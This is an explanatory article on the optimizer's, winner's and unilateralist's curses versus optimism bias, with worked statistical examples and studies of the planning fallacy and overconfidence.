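# Selection on noisy estimates versus optimism bias: why those who take a risk tend to have underestimated it

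## What are the two explanations of overoptimistic risk-takers?

People and organisations that take on risky projects tend to get less from them than they expected. Costs run over, profits fall short, and dangers turn out larger than they looked. Psychologists explain this by optimism bias, a tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. Statisticians and economists have another explanation, a selection effect that requires no such tendency. Projects go ahead when their estimates look good, and some estimates look good only by chance, so the projects that go ahead are more likely than the rejected ones to have been overestimated. A company board that keeps approving disappointing factories needs to know which explanation is right, and so does anyone judging an AI developer that goes ahead because it worries less than others do.

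An imaginary firm has a hundred investment proposals and money for ten. Its analysts forecast the profit from each proposal, and the board approves the ten with the highest forecasts, which average $15 million. Five years later the ten projects have earned $11 million on average, and eight have earned less than forecast.

The finance director suspects that the analysts are too optimistic, since they are close to the people who came up with the proposals and imagine each one going as planned. If so, they overestimated all hundred proposals by about $4 million each. The ninety that the board turned down would have disappointed just as badly, and so would any ten picked at random.

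The chief analyst answers that the team is not biased in either direction. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, and the errors cancel out across all hundred. But the board chose the ten highest forecasts, and a forecast can be among the highest because the project is good, because the analyst happened to err upward, or both. One analyst called three customers who were having a good year, and the board funded that proposal. It turned down an equally good proposal from a colleague who had called three customers having a bad year. If the chief analyst is right, ten proposals picked at random would have earned, on average, what the team forecast.

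The firm's accounts fit both explanations. The chief analyst's explanation is an old one in corporate finance. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, traces it to work by Brown in 1974 and Smidt in 1979, who noted that forecasts for adopted projects will look too high simply because firms do not adopt projects with low forecasts.

### Estimates, errors and surprises

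An estimate is the figure a decision-maker has before choosing. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, contrasts it with the true value, the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Real analysts have limited time and money, so the two figures differ.

The forecast error is the forecast value minus the true value, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. A project forecast at $15 million but truly worth $11 million has an error of plus $4 million. For costs, the error is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, so that a positive number still means the forecast was too optimistic. A plant budgeted at $20 million that cost $26 million to build has an error of plus $6 million. Dangers are treated like costs, since underestimating them is also too optimistic.

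Estimates can be wrong because of bias or noise. Summers (2019), in *Product Development*, an article for drug-company executives, illustrates the difference with arrows shot at a target. Bias is like a bow with misaligned sights, which sends every arrow to the right of the bullseye, perhaps in a tight cluster. Noise is random error that leans neither way on average, like a shaky hand that scatters arrows all around the bullseye. Estimates are unbiased if their errors average zero across all the candidates estimated, whether or not they were chosen. An unbiased forecast of a single project can therefore still be badly wrong.

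Post-decision surprise, a term from Harrison and March's *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (1984), is the gap between what a decision-maker expected of the chosen option and what it delivered. Muehlhauser subtracts the expectation from the result, so a disappointment is negative, the opposite sign from a hopeful forecast error. Post-decision surprise also differs from forecast error because it includes luck that arrived after the decision, such as a warehouse fire or a boom in demand, which no estimate could have accounted for. Over many separate projects this luck mostly cancels out, so the average disappointment is roughly the average forecast error of the projects the firm chose. The luck does not cancel out when one shock hits every project at once. A recession in year two, for example, could have made all ten of the firm's projects fall short without any bias or selection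 effect.

### All the candidates or only the chosen ones

The finance director and the chief analyst agree that forecasts for the ten approved projects were $4 million too high on average, but they disagree about the forecasts for the other ninety. The table shows the average forecast errors, in millions of dollars, implied by each person's account and by an even mixture of the two.

| Account | All 100 proposals | The 10 approved | The 90 rejected |
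|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts lean hopeful, with no noise | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Analysts lean neither way, with noise | 0 | +4.0 | −0.4 |
| Half of the gap from each | +2.0 | +4.0 | +1.8 |

The odd-looking entry, −0.4, follows from arithmetic. If the errors across all hundred proposals sum to zero and the estimates for the ten approved ones were too optimistic by a total of $40 million, the estimates for the ninety rejected ones must have been too pessimistic by the same total, or a little over $0.4 million each. The chief analyst must therefore accept that the rejected projects were slightly better than they looked, which nobody can check because the firm never built them. Its records cover only the middle column, which is the same in every row.

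In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, a paper on road and railway projects, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) base their argument on the difference between the average forecast error across all projects and the average error among those built. They call forecasts unbiased when the first average is zero. In their simplest example, every project has the same true payoff, and the forecasts scatter above and below it. The decision-maker builds only the projects whose forecasts exceed some threshold, so almost all the built projects have forecasts that were too high. The decision-maker learns the true payoffs of only the built projects and is disappointed on average.

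The effect occurs whether a decision-maker picks a single winner or approves many options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave that name to the disappointment that follows from taking the option with the highest estimate, and they attributed it to the selection process rather than to bias in the estimates. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, extends the point to any uncertain prospect chosen because its estimate clears a positive threshold. A board that approves every proposal forecast to earn more than $12 million is therefore in the same position as a board that ranks the proposals and takes the top ten. Eliasson and Fosgerau require only that a better forecast makes approval more likely, so a board that also considers politics and personal loyalties will still be disappointed on average.

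Selection on noisy estimates can produce overoptimistic errors even when no person makes the estimates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) deals with automated loops that test proposed changes to an AI system and keep the ones that measure well. Suppose that a proposed change is harmful and that the test is noisy but unbiased. Over many tests, the measurements average out to the true effect, but the loop accepts the change only when noise makes the harm look like a gain. Every acceptance of that change therefore rests on an overestimate. Human forecasters may still be optimistic, but a run of overestimates among accepted projects does not prove that they are.

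The chief analyst's claim is harder to state and check because the hundred proposals may already have been selected from a longer list. Perhaps the staff began with three hundred ideas and dropped two hundred after some rough sums. Eliasson and Fosgerau observe that a full appraisal of a large transport project is expensive, so nobody orders one until an earlier, cruder estimate has looked promising. They find it hard to imagine a list of projects that is not already heavily selected. If the rough sums and the later forecasts share some mistakes, the forecasts for the hundred will be too high on average even if no analyst is biased towards optimism. "All the candidates" therefore has to include the ideas dropped before the full appraisals.

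In its psychological sense, optimism bias is a habit of mind that exists before any selection, and it would show in the first column of the table. But some authors use the phrase for the gap in the middle column, whatever its cause. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) applies it to a purely statistical effect in decisions based on fitted models, and Eliasson and Fosgerau ask in their running title whether "optimism bias" in project appraisal comes from deception or selection. Readers who see the phrase in a report on cost overruns should check which sense the writer intends.

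### Deliberate understatement

Someone at the firm may also have lied. A division head who knows that a plant will cost $26 million may write $20 million, because other divisions want the same money and an honest figure would lose. The name for this is strategic misrepresentation: deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the causes of bad forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. By delusion they mean chiefly the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating one's own project although similar ones are known to have overrun. Selection on noisy estimates is not among their headings, and with it the list of explanations for the firm's $4 million gap has three main entries: sincere optimism, selection, and misrepresentation. (Bad luck is a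 fair excuse for one project and a poor one for a long run of them, unless they all met the same misfortune.)

Any test has to rule out misrepresentation separately, because in the table it looks the same as sincere optimism. If every sponsor padded the figures by $4 million, the errors would be +4.0 in all three columns. Even a firm that somehow learned the true worth of its ninety rejects could therefore find out whether selection contributed to the errors, but not whether its forecasters had believed their own numbers. The causes can also reinforce one another. Sponsors differ in how much they pad and analysts in how optimistic they are by temperament, so a board that picks the highest forecasts will pick a disproportionate share from the sponsors who pad most and the analysts who are most optimistic.

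### Who is to blame, and what to do about it

If the finance director is right, the problem is how the analysts think, and the remedy is to change how they forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past projects rather than from the details of the current one. For deception, they recommend transparency, accountability and better incentives, because a sponsor who understates costs on purpose already knows the record and wouldn't be helped by better forecasting methods.

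If the chief analyst is right, the analysts have done nothing wrong, and an equally careful team would produce the same disappointment five years later. Summers rejects the common belief in the drug industry that biased evaluation explains poor returns and that the disappointment will vanish once the biases do. Under the selection account, the board has to change how it reads the forecasts. It should mark down the highest ones before it budgets on them, and mark them down further where forecasts of that kind are noisy. Smith and Winkler call their version of this correction "disciplined skepticism".

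The board's choice of projects may have been sound. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is expecting too much of good decisions, not making bad ones. If the forecasts were all equally noisy, the ten top-ranked projects were still the best bets available, and the firm's only mistake was to count on $15 million from each. But if some forecasts were much noisier than others, the board probably funded some of the wrong projects too. As titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a speculative option is more likely than a well-evidenced one to be wildly overestimated, which can rank it higher than it deserves.

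A remedy for one fault can leave another in place. Suppose the analysts' forecasts are biased upward by $4 million on every project, and the board, persuaded by the chief analyst, lowers each high forecast towards the average of the hundred. That average is also $4 million too high, so most of the disappointment remains. Now suppose the selection account is true, and the board demands a higher forecast before approving a project. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that a stricter hurdle increases the average error among approved projects, because a proposal then needs more luck to pass.

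In *Naive Calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2024) model a subtler mistake. A manager sees in the company's records that past estimates ran 10% above results, and reasonably takes 10% off the next one. But the estimates may have been unbiased, since the gap can arise because the records include only projects that earlier managers chose to carry out. Deducting the average gap is also too much for a proposal that only just looks worth doing, because that average comes partly from projects with very high estimates, where upward errors are largest. In the model, the manager becomes too cautious and rejects projects that would have been profitable. The caution then increases, because only still higher estimates are accepted, so new records show a wider gap than the old ones and the next manager to consult them deducts more.

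## How can unbiased estimates disappoint the people who act on them?

The chief analyst's explanation works only if choosing the ten highest of a hundred forecasts can by itself produce a gap as large as $4 million. We can check this by calculating the average error to expect in the chosen ten.

### A noisy forecast and a hurdle

A project's true value is X and its estimate is Y = X + e, where e is the error. The errors average zero across all the candidates and are independent of the true values, so a good project is no more likely than a bad one to be overestimated. The board approves every project whose estimate exceeds a hurdle.

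Suppose the hurdle is $12 million. A project truly worth $11 million passes only if it is overestimated by more than $1 million, while one truly worth $14 million passes unless it is underestimated by more than $2 million. In both cases the board screens out the lowest errors, so if all the errors average zero, those that remain average more than zero. This holds for any true value and any pattern of noise, provided the noise is sometimes large enough to change the decision. The same applies to costs. In *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, the decision-maker favours projects that look cheap, so the chosen ones tend to be those whose costs the estimators set too low.

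To calculate the size of the effect, we assume that X and e both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically differs from its average, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Since X and e are independent, the variance of Y is the sum of their variances.

When a project's estimate is well above the average, we can expect part of the excess to be real and the rest to be error. If true values and errors are normally distributed, the expected shares are proportional to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the excess is error on average. If the errors have only a quarter of the variance of the true values, a fifth of the excess is error on average.

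The last step is to average over all the projects that pass. Express the hurdle as a number of standard deviations of Y above or below the average estimate, and let m be the mean of a standard normal variable (average zero, standard deviation one) counting only its values above that point. The approved estimates then exceed the average of all estimates by m standard deviations of Y. Multiplying by the share that is error gives the selection effect:

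average error among approved projects = (variance of e ÷ standard deviation of Y) × m

Suppose both variances equal 1 and the average project is worth zero. The standard deviation of Y is then the square root of 2, or 1.41. If the top 10% of projects go ahead, m is 1.755 and the approved estimates average 2.48. The true values of the approved projects average 1.24, so the average error is also 1.24. If the top half go ahead, m falls to 0.80 and the average error to 0.56.

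The imaginary firm's results fit this formula. Suppose its hundred proposals are worth $7 million on average, and the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of about $3.2 million. The ten highest forecasts should then average about $15 million, and the true values of those ten projects about $11 million, as they did. When the two variances are equal and a tenth of the projects go ahead, 95% of the approved projects have forecasts that were too high, compared with half of all proposals.

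The table shows how the average error depends on the noise, the spread of true values and the share approved. The figures are rounded.

| Standard deviation of true values | Standard deviation of errors | Share approved | Average estimate | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
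| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 3.92 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 3.92 | 3.14 | 0.78 |

Disappointment grows as the board becomes choosier, but it is even more sensitive to noise. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 2 raises the average error from 1.24 to 3.14. Doubling the spread of the true values instead lowers it to 0.78, because a high estimate is then more likely to come from a good project. The approved estimates average 3.92 in both of these cases, shown in the last two rows, but error makes up most of that average only when the noise is doubled. A board that sees only the forecasts cannot tell how much of the average is error.

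### Picking the highest of several estimates

A decision-maker who needs only one project may set no hurdle and take the project with the highest estimate. The optimizer's curse, in its original form, is the disappointment that tends to follow from this choice. Smith and Winkler illustrated it with three options that are all worth zero and whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who always takes the top option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

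More options make the disappointment worse, though at a diminishing rate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from their paper showing that the expected disappointment, measured in standard deviations of the errors, is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about 2 with thirty. If each estimate is typically off by $1 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will fall short by about $1.5 million on average.

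Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as, in a sense, the worst case, because even someone with perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. They also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as Δ grows. The figures they published for this case in 2006 were wrong. They attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation and published new figures in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

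| Gap Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1 between options, a decision-maker picks the best option nearly three times in four and still overestimates the chosen option by more than half a standard deviation. The old figures, which Ben-Haim's notes reprint, wrongly make the curse appear almost to vanish once options differ by more than the typical error.

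Ben-Haim proves that if estimates are unbiased, the average error (estimate minus true value) of the top-ranked option is never negative. The top-ranked option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher, so its error is at least as large. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so that option's error averages zero, and the top-ranked option's error must average zero or more. The proof does not require errors to follow a bell curve or to be independent. The average is zero only if the truly best option always ranks top or ties for top.

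Harrison and March use "post-decision surprise" for both pleasant surprises and disappointments. A decision-maker who approves the top tenth of projects in the equal-variance example should expect an average surprise of −1.24, though a few projects will beat their forecasts. Neither those few successes nor a single failure would show whether the forecasts were biased.

Several people discovered the idea independently. Gelman recalls co-writing "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's paper and overlapped heavily with it. Other researchers cited Gelman's paper three times in twenty years.

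### Several people judging the same thing

The same arithmetic applies when, instead of one decision-maker comparing many projects, many people estimate the value of one thing and the person with the highest estimate acts. If five people make independent, unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 on average, which is also the average disappointment from picking the best-looking of five equally good projects. Because everyone is judging the same thing, their estimates differ only because of noise, so Smith and Winkler's worst case always applies.

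In auctions, this disappointment is called the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of seabed where the oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates vary widely but are right on average. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil. The engineers wrote that a bidder might feel fine about beating two or three rivals but should feel "ill" after beating fifty.

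Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than its experts forecast. Only the second, milder form follows directly from selection on noisy estimates. Whether the winner also loses money depends on how far it bid below its estimate. Kagel and Levin stress in *Winner's Curse* that even bidders with unbiased estimates have to take into account that, if they win, their estimate was among the highest.

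The engineers were also describing one company's results over many auctions. *On Competitive Bidding*, which builds a mathematical model of their hypothesis, quotes them as saying that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. Its estimates may be correct on average for all the tracts it bids on but too high for the tracts it drills. A company that checked its experts' estimates only against the wells it drilled would conclude that the experts were optimists.

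*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) shows that winners can overpay even when people on average guess too low. In the experiment, 419 business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8, in groups of 4 to 26. They also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the closest guess. The estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Someone who looked only at the winners would have concluded that the students overvalued the jars, although on average they undervalued them. The experiment is not a pure test of noisy estimates, because some students may have bid high out of a wish to win, and Bazerman and Samuelson accept that winning can be worth something in itself.

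The oil industry's own results are harder to interpret, because both optimism and selection could explain the companies' disappointment. Thaler reports a study by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, on which companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value before tax. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and different oil prices and found that the companies made money. Even so, they calculated that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less. They suggested that the companies may have systematically overvalued the tracts or failed to allow fully for the winner's curse. Mead and his colleagues attributed the poor returns from the earliest sales to "excessive enthusiasm" about how much oil there was.

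### When anyone can act alone

When any of several people can take a step that affects everyone, nobody has to outbid the others, and the person with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse and illustrate it with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner there, released a couple of dozen European rabbits, saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

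In their model, every actor wants what is best for the group and goes ahead only if the step looks beneficial. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus an independent error. If the step is harmful and each actor has a probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

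The opposite mistake is much rarer. If the true value is +1, the group misses the opportunity only if all five actors hold back, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. The average of independent estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, while the highest estimate tends to move further above it. A larger group therefore makes better decisions if it votes, but is more likely to act when it shouldn't if any member can act alone.

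Bostrom and colleagues emphasise that no actor in the model is biased or selfish, since the errors are symmetrical and all the actors have the same goal. Only the group as a whole is biased towards action, and replacing its members with calmer people would not remove that bias if their estimates were equally noisy and still right on average. In a footnote to an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas add that optimism bias would make a mistaken step more likely but is a separate problem. An optimistic actor might take a very harmful step even if nobody else could act. If the actors are pessimistic instead, the chance of a mistaken step still rises with their number, as long as large enough errors are possible.

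Actors who know about the curse can allow for it by demanding a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case where the true values of possible steps average zero and both the values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of 1. When any member of a group can block a step, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the curse works in reverse. The group does too little because its most pessimistic member decides.

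The three curses differ in who selects and in what the disappointed party could have noticed. A board can count the proposals on its list, and a bidder usually knows that rivals exist, but someone who could act alone may not know how many others considered the same step and quietly decided against it.

### When people share their mistakes

The figures for bidders and lone actors assume that each person's error is independent of everyone else's. But people read the same reports, train at the same universities and talk to one another, so they share some errors. Bostrom and colleagues note that real agents' information is probably not independent, which makes the calculation much more complicated.

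Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average disappointment is zero. In practice, errors are often partly shared. Every plan for developing an oil field, for example, may rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, and a wrong guess makes all the plans look better or worse together.

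The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose five actors each estimate the value of the harmful step, whose true value is −1, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent, at least one actor goes ahead 58% of the time. If half of the variance in each error comes from a source common to all five, this falls to about 41%. If the errors are identical, the five actors behave like one, and the figure is 16%. Shared error also makes the highest estimate less inflated. On average, the highest of the five is too high by 1.16 with independent errors, by 0.82 with half the variance in common, and not at all with identical errors.

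Shared errors weaken selection among people but not among projects. Suppose five firms rely on one consultant's forecasts, which are noisy but unbiased. The firms will agree about every project, so none will be more reckless than the others. But they will all go ahead with the projects the consultant happened to overrate, and all five will be disappointed. An outsider could mistake this for industry-wide optimism. Agreement among the people who go ahead is therefore weak evidence against a selection effect unless they made their estimates independently.

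### Better than random, but not always good

A choice that disappoints can still be much better than a random one. In the equal-variance example, the approved tenth of projects is worth 1.24 on average, while a random tenth would be worth zero. A board that knew every true value could have reached 1.755, so choosing by noisy forecasts achieved about 70% of the possible gain. The imaginary firm's ten projects earned $11 million each, compared with the $7 million each that ten chosen at random would have earned.

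*Valuing Winners* (2026) is about choosing between treatments after a randomised experiment. It measures the quality of a choice by regret, the loss from not having chosen the best treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the decision-maker picks, not on the estimate of its effect, so uncorrected estimates can still be good for choosing.

Choosing the projects with the highest forecasts does not always select better ones. If all the projects are equally good, the chosen ones are no better than the rest. A gross error can also spoil the ranking, even when the forecasts are otherwise equally noisy. For example, a typing mistake that turns $7 million into $70 million can put an ordinary project at the top of the list.

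Selected projects can also be better than average and still not be worth doing. Suppose a batch of proposals would lose an average of $2 million each, and the true values and forecast errors each have a standard deviation of $1 million. The board approves any proposal that is forecast to make money. About 8% pass, with an average forecast profit of $0.64 million, but they lose an average of $0.68 million. That is about a third of what randomly chosen proposals would lose, but approving nothing would have been better. If the board had first moved each forecast halfway towards the batch's average, a correction called shrinkage, only about two proposals in a thousand would have passed.

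## What is the evidence that people are psychologically too optimistic?

Selection can lead to disappointment even for people with no bias, but people may also be biased. The most useful evidence comes from forecasts of tasks that people did not pick for looking quick or easy. If those forecasts are still too optimistic on average, selection cannot be the reason.

### Plans and track records

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who named the planning fallacy in 1979, distinguished two ways of predicting how long a task will take. People taking the inside view think through the steps of the task, while people taking the outside view look at how similar tasks have gone. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, argue that people usually take the inside view of their own work. An academic can therefore take home a full briefcase every Friday, intending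 to finish everything in it, despite knowing that they have never finished more than the first job or two over a weekend.

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells a story in which Kahneman himself was too optimistic. He and several colleagues were planning a textbook and agreed that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the one member of the group who knew the field well how long such books usually took. The colleague could not recall any that had taken less than seven years, and said that about 40% of such projects were never finished. The group debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years. Selection might explain the first estimate, because a group that had guessed seven years might never have started, but it does not explain why the group ignored the record of similar projects after hearing it.

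Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo applied the idea to business in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that managers treat each decision as unique, which causes two errors that partly offset each other. Managers forecast too optimistically because they rely on the plan for a project and neglect the results of similar projects. They are also too cautious in their choices, because they judge each gamble alone and forget that gains and losses average out over many gambles. A manager can therefore overestimate a project's prospects and still take no more risk than is sensible.

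Psychologists have proposed several causes for these optimistic forecasts. People plan a task by imagining each step leading to the next, and they rarely imagine interruptions such as a broken printer or a week of flu. They may also forget earlier delays or explain them away. The academic with the briefcase can blame last weekend's failure on visiting in-laws and expect to finish this weekend because they have gone home. Wishful thinking may also play a part, since people who want a job to be over soon may find reasons to believe it will be.

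### A task that nobody chose

In the best-known of their five studies, Buehler and his co-authors telephoned 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% of the whole group finished by the date they predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date. Random error alone would have made some students finish well ahead of their predictions, but almost none did.

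Students may have chosen thesis topics that looked manageable, but they made these predictions much later, when most of the work was done. Selection is a bigger problem in two of the other studies. In one, students named a school project and a personal task that they intended to finish within a week. A student could name a two-week essay that they expected to take five days, but not a five-day essay that they expected to take two weeks. The instructions therefore favoured tasks that students had underestimated. The same applies to the other study, of school projects that students planned to finish within two weeks.

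The cleanest test used a task that the researchers assigned. Each of 123 students had to complete the same computer tutorial, which took about an hour, by a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when they finished. The 41 students who received no special instructions predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days on average, but they took 6.8. This gap is not a selection effect, because the students couldn't choose the tutorial for its short estimate or drop it for a long one.

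| Task | Who chose it | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | Student, well before predicting | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School project for the coming week | Student, when predicting | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Personal task for the coming week | Student, when predicting | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project for the coming two weeks | Student, when predicting | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
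| Computer tutorial | Researchers | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The tutorial took 24% longer than predicted, the theses 64% longer, and the tasks that students named for the coming week 84% longer. Selection may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed in length and in how firm their deadlines were. The school projects planned for two weeks overran by only 18%, even though students had picked them.

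The students' stated confidence counts against the explanation that they gave the most likely finishing date without bias and a few long delays pushed the average above it. On average, they were 74% sure that they would finish the week's school project on time, and 37% did. For the two-week projects, they were 84% sure, and 44% did. But students picked the tasks in these studies, so some of the excess confidence could come from selection too.

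Buehler's team also looked for the cause of the errors. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their remarks were about plans for getting the work done, 7% were about earlier projects and 3% were about possible problems. This fits the inside view. But students who met their predictions were no more likely than the others to have mentioned the past, so the remarks do not show that neglecting the past made the predictions worse.

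The tutorial experiment gives better evidence on that point. One group of students recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments, but their predictions were still a day too early. Another group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that might happen. Their predictions were right on average, and 60% of them finished on time. But their typical miss was 1.9 days, about the same as the first group's 1.8. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who remained too optimistic. The exercise may have worked simply by making students imagine things going wrong.

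In the last study, other students read about the people who had done the tutorial and predicted when each of them would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, 1.7 days too late, and mentioned possible problems far more often than the people doing the task had. Both groups were predicting the same finishing times, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain why they erred in opposite directions. The difference could come from wishful thinking, since the observers had no reason to want an early finish, or from the first group's absorption in detailed plans, which the observers lacked.

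*Backward planning* cites later studies that found the planning fallacy in many other settings, including personal, academic and work-related tasks. It also reports experiments on a possible remedy, in which people who planned backwards from the finish predicted longer and less biased times. However, *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites research in which people overestimated how long short tasks would take.

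### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy complain that researchers use "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking your past or future performance is better than it really is. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you are better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that your estimate is accurate, whether it is too high or too low.

They measured all three errors in an experiment with 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant by giving a probability for every possible score. Honest probabilities earned them the most money. In the table, positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

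| Quizzes | Actual score | Students' estimate of their own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores but thought that others had done even better. On easy quizzes they did the opposite, underestimating their own scores and thinking that others had done even worse. Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to optimism. Before a quiz, the students expected to get about 5.4 questions right. Afterwards they had only a rough idea of how they had done, so it was sensible to move their estimates some way towards what they had expected. This made the estimates too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. The students knew even less about other people's scores, so they moved those estimates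 further.

A researcher who sets only hard quizzes will therefore find overestimation even if people have no general tendency towards it. Picking tasks for their difficulty creates an average error much as picking projects for their forecasts does. But this explanation does not work for the computer tutorial. The students recalled usually finishing assignments about a day before the deadline, which for the tutorial would have meant about nine days on average. Moving their predictions towards that experience would have made them later than the 5.5 days they predicted.

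Overprecision was more consistent, with students too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty. For each estimate, Moore and Healy worked out the range of scores that the student thought was about 90% likely to contain the true score. The ranges contained it 73% of the time overall, and only 55% of the time when students had not yet seen the quiz. In earlier studies, where people answered questions such as how long the Nile is, 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

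Of the three errors, overestimation leads most directly to taking too much risk, since a person who overrates the chance of success will accept gambles that aren't worth taking. Overplacement matters mainly in contests, where it can also make people too cautious. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes market-entry research in which people overplaced themselves in markets that looked easy, and too few entered markets that looked hard.

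The effect of overprecision depends on the decision. A manager who is too sure of a forecast will keep too little money in reserve if the forecast is high, and will reject a project worth investigating further if it is low. When the danger comes from rare extremes, overprecision leads people to take too much risk even if their central estimate is right. For example, an engineer who knows the average height of a river's floods but underestimates how much they vary will build the dam too low.

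Much of the popular evidence for overconfidence comes from surveys in which most people rate themselves better than average, for instance as drivers. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that rational people can give such answers. Suppose that 50 of 100 drivers are careful and never crash, while each of the other 50 has a 40% chance of crashing in the first year. After a year, about 20 drivers have crashed and know that they are in the worse half. Of the 80 who have not, 50 are careful, so each of the 80 can reasonably put their chance of being in the better half at 62.5%. Four drivers in five then rate themselves as probably better than the median, without any error in reasoning. Some survey respondents may still overrate themselves relative to others, but the share who claim to be above average does not show how much of this there is.

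### Managers who think their project is unique

Kahneman and Lovallo blamed bold forecasts on the habit of treating each decision as unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the idea on 219 completed IT projects from 34 organisations. They asked project managers how far they agreed, on a scale from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. Their fitted line runs from about 6% under budget at the bottom of the scale to about 38% over budget at the top. The estimated chance of an extreme overrun (76% or more) rises from 1% to 37% over the same range. They found no significant link with delays or with shortfalls in benefits, but they had data on delays for only 108 projects and on benefits for only 38.

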